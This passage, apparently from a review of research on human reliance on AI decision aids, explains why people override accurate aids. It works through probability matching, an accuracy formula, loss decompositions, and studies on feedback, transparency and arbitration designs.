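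These results show how much the overrides hurt performance, but not why people made them. No group worked without the AI, so the participants' own accuracy is unknown. Participants received no outcome feedback, and the researchers asked them to rate their trust in the AI, not to estimate its accuracy. They may have underestimated the AI, overestimated their own knowledge of cars, or judged both accurately but still made poor decisions about when to override.

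### A right estimate used badly

The person in the earlier example is right 80% of the time and has a 90% reliable aid. Suppose they correctly believe that the aid is right in 69% of disagreements, and so follow it in a random 69% of them. This strategy, called probability matching, feels reasonable but lowers their accuracy to 87%. Always following the aid would give them 90%, because in each disagreement the aid is more likely to be right than they are.

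*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy that results from any pattern of acceptance:

accuracy = hr + h(1 − r)(1 − F) + (1 − h)rH

Here H is how often the person accepts right advice when their own answer is wrong, and F is how often they accept wrong advice when their own answer is right. For the same person and aid:

| What the person does in disagreements | H | F | Accuracy |
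|---|---|---|---|
| Always overrides | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Follows a random 43% of the time | 43% | 43% | 84% |
| Follows a random 69% of the time | 69% | 69% | 87% |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Overrides mainly when the aid is wrong | 95% | 60% | 92% |

Correcting an estimate of 75% to the true 90% would therefore help some people more than others. People who always back the likelier answer would gain 10 points, moving from the first row to the fourth, while people who match probabilities would gain less than 3, moving from the second row to the third. Neither group would reach the last row, because they can't tell from an overall percentage when the aid is wrong.

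Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two kinds of loss in data from earlier experiments. They calculate the best score a person could have achieved while following the AI as often as they actually did. The loss from following the AI too often or too seldom is the gap between that score and the best score possible without that limit. The loss from following it in the wrong cases is the gap between that score and the person's actual score.

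Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test. People followed the AI too often, but nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants, and when r is close to h, following the AI too often should reduce performance only slightly. The size of the loss from misjudging recommendations is less certain, because the main analysis compares people with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows how each recorded case turned out, which nobody could. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

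People may also override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Barriers to AI Adoption* considers workers whose evaluators penalise them for visibly relying on AI. If the penalty matters as much to a worker as 8 percentage points of accuracy, a worker who knows that the AI is right 90% of the time will override it whenever they are more than 82% sure of their own answer. An observer would see the same behaviour from a worker who had no such worry but thought the AI was right only 82% of the time.

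*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) suggests effort as another reason. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had learned that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, but working with probabilities takes attention that people may prefer to give to something else.

### Telling a wrong estimate from a wrong use

A correct estimate of an aid's reliability isn't always enough to make people rely on it. The clearest evidence comes from Dzindolet and colleagues, who describe versions of the camouflaged-soldier task in which students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. Some students then learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Finally, the students chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine their reward on ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were,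 81% chose their own answers.

If the ten trials came from the slides they had just completed, as some of their comments suggest, these students had no reason to doubt that the figures applied. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which might reflect a mistaken belief. Others felt that a reward should depend on their own work, which one described as seeming "more 'fair' to me". A better estimate of the aid would not change that person's mind. But beliefs about the aid also mattered. In later work with the same task, feedback about the aid's superior performance made students less likely to reject it.

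Researchers could find out which problem a person has by asking them, just before the decision, to estimate the aid's reliability, their own accuracy, and the chance that the aid is right in this disagreement. If the first two estimates are wrong and the rest follows from them, the problem is in those two estimates. If the first two are right but the third is wrong, the person has combined them badly. If all three are right and the person still overrides an aid that they think is probably correct, the cause must be in how they choose.

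Stated beliefs predicted delegation in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that correcting those beliefs would change some decisions. But some students in the vessel experiments accepted advice at a rate closer to the aid's true reliability than to their own estimate, and many of Jones and colleagues' participants followed an assistant that they rated as unreliable. A more accurate estimate might have little effect on these people's decisions.

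Researchers can also change people's estimates while keeping the aid's record the same. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people in a simulated warehouse were told that their aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. If the more accurate group also made better decisions, that would suggest the estimates were the cause, though false figures should not be used as a remedy outside a laboratory.

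Researchers can also give people the correct figures and observe how they use them. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants learned that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and could consult it when they were unsure. The study reports that comparing accuracies promotes use of the aid, as one would expect if people know r but haven't thought about h. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, by contrast, telling people an AI's accuracy hardly changed how they responded to its advice. When the AI said that someone was over 21, participants who had thought this less likely moved towards a probability of 59% if they knew the AI's accuracy and 64% if they didn't. When it said "under 21", both groups moved towards 31%.

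If the problem is recognising which recommendations are wrong, people need information about individual cases. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice that was 65% or 90% reliable. Some also saw how the aid had calculated its scores, so they could check whether it had left out a storm or misjudged its effect. Without this detail, people rejected more good advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. The detail removed that difference, but it didn't stop people from accepting the more reliable aid's occasional bad advice, perhaps because they had stopped checking. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that this kind of detail helped people use an aid accurately, while information about the aid's confidence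 did not.

A different arrangement, described in *Beyond AI advice*, avoids the need for an estimate. When the first person and the AI disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the first one's answer decides. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the result is right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for always following the AI. The second person would have to judge 26 of every 100 cases, and the advantage would shrink if both people tended to make the same mistakes.
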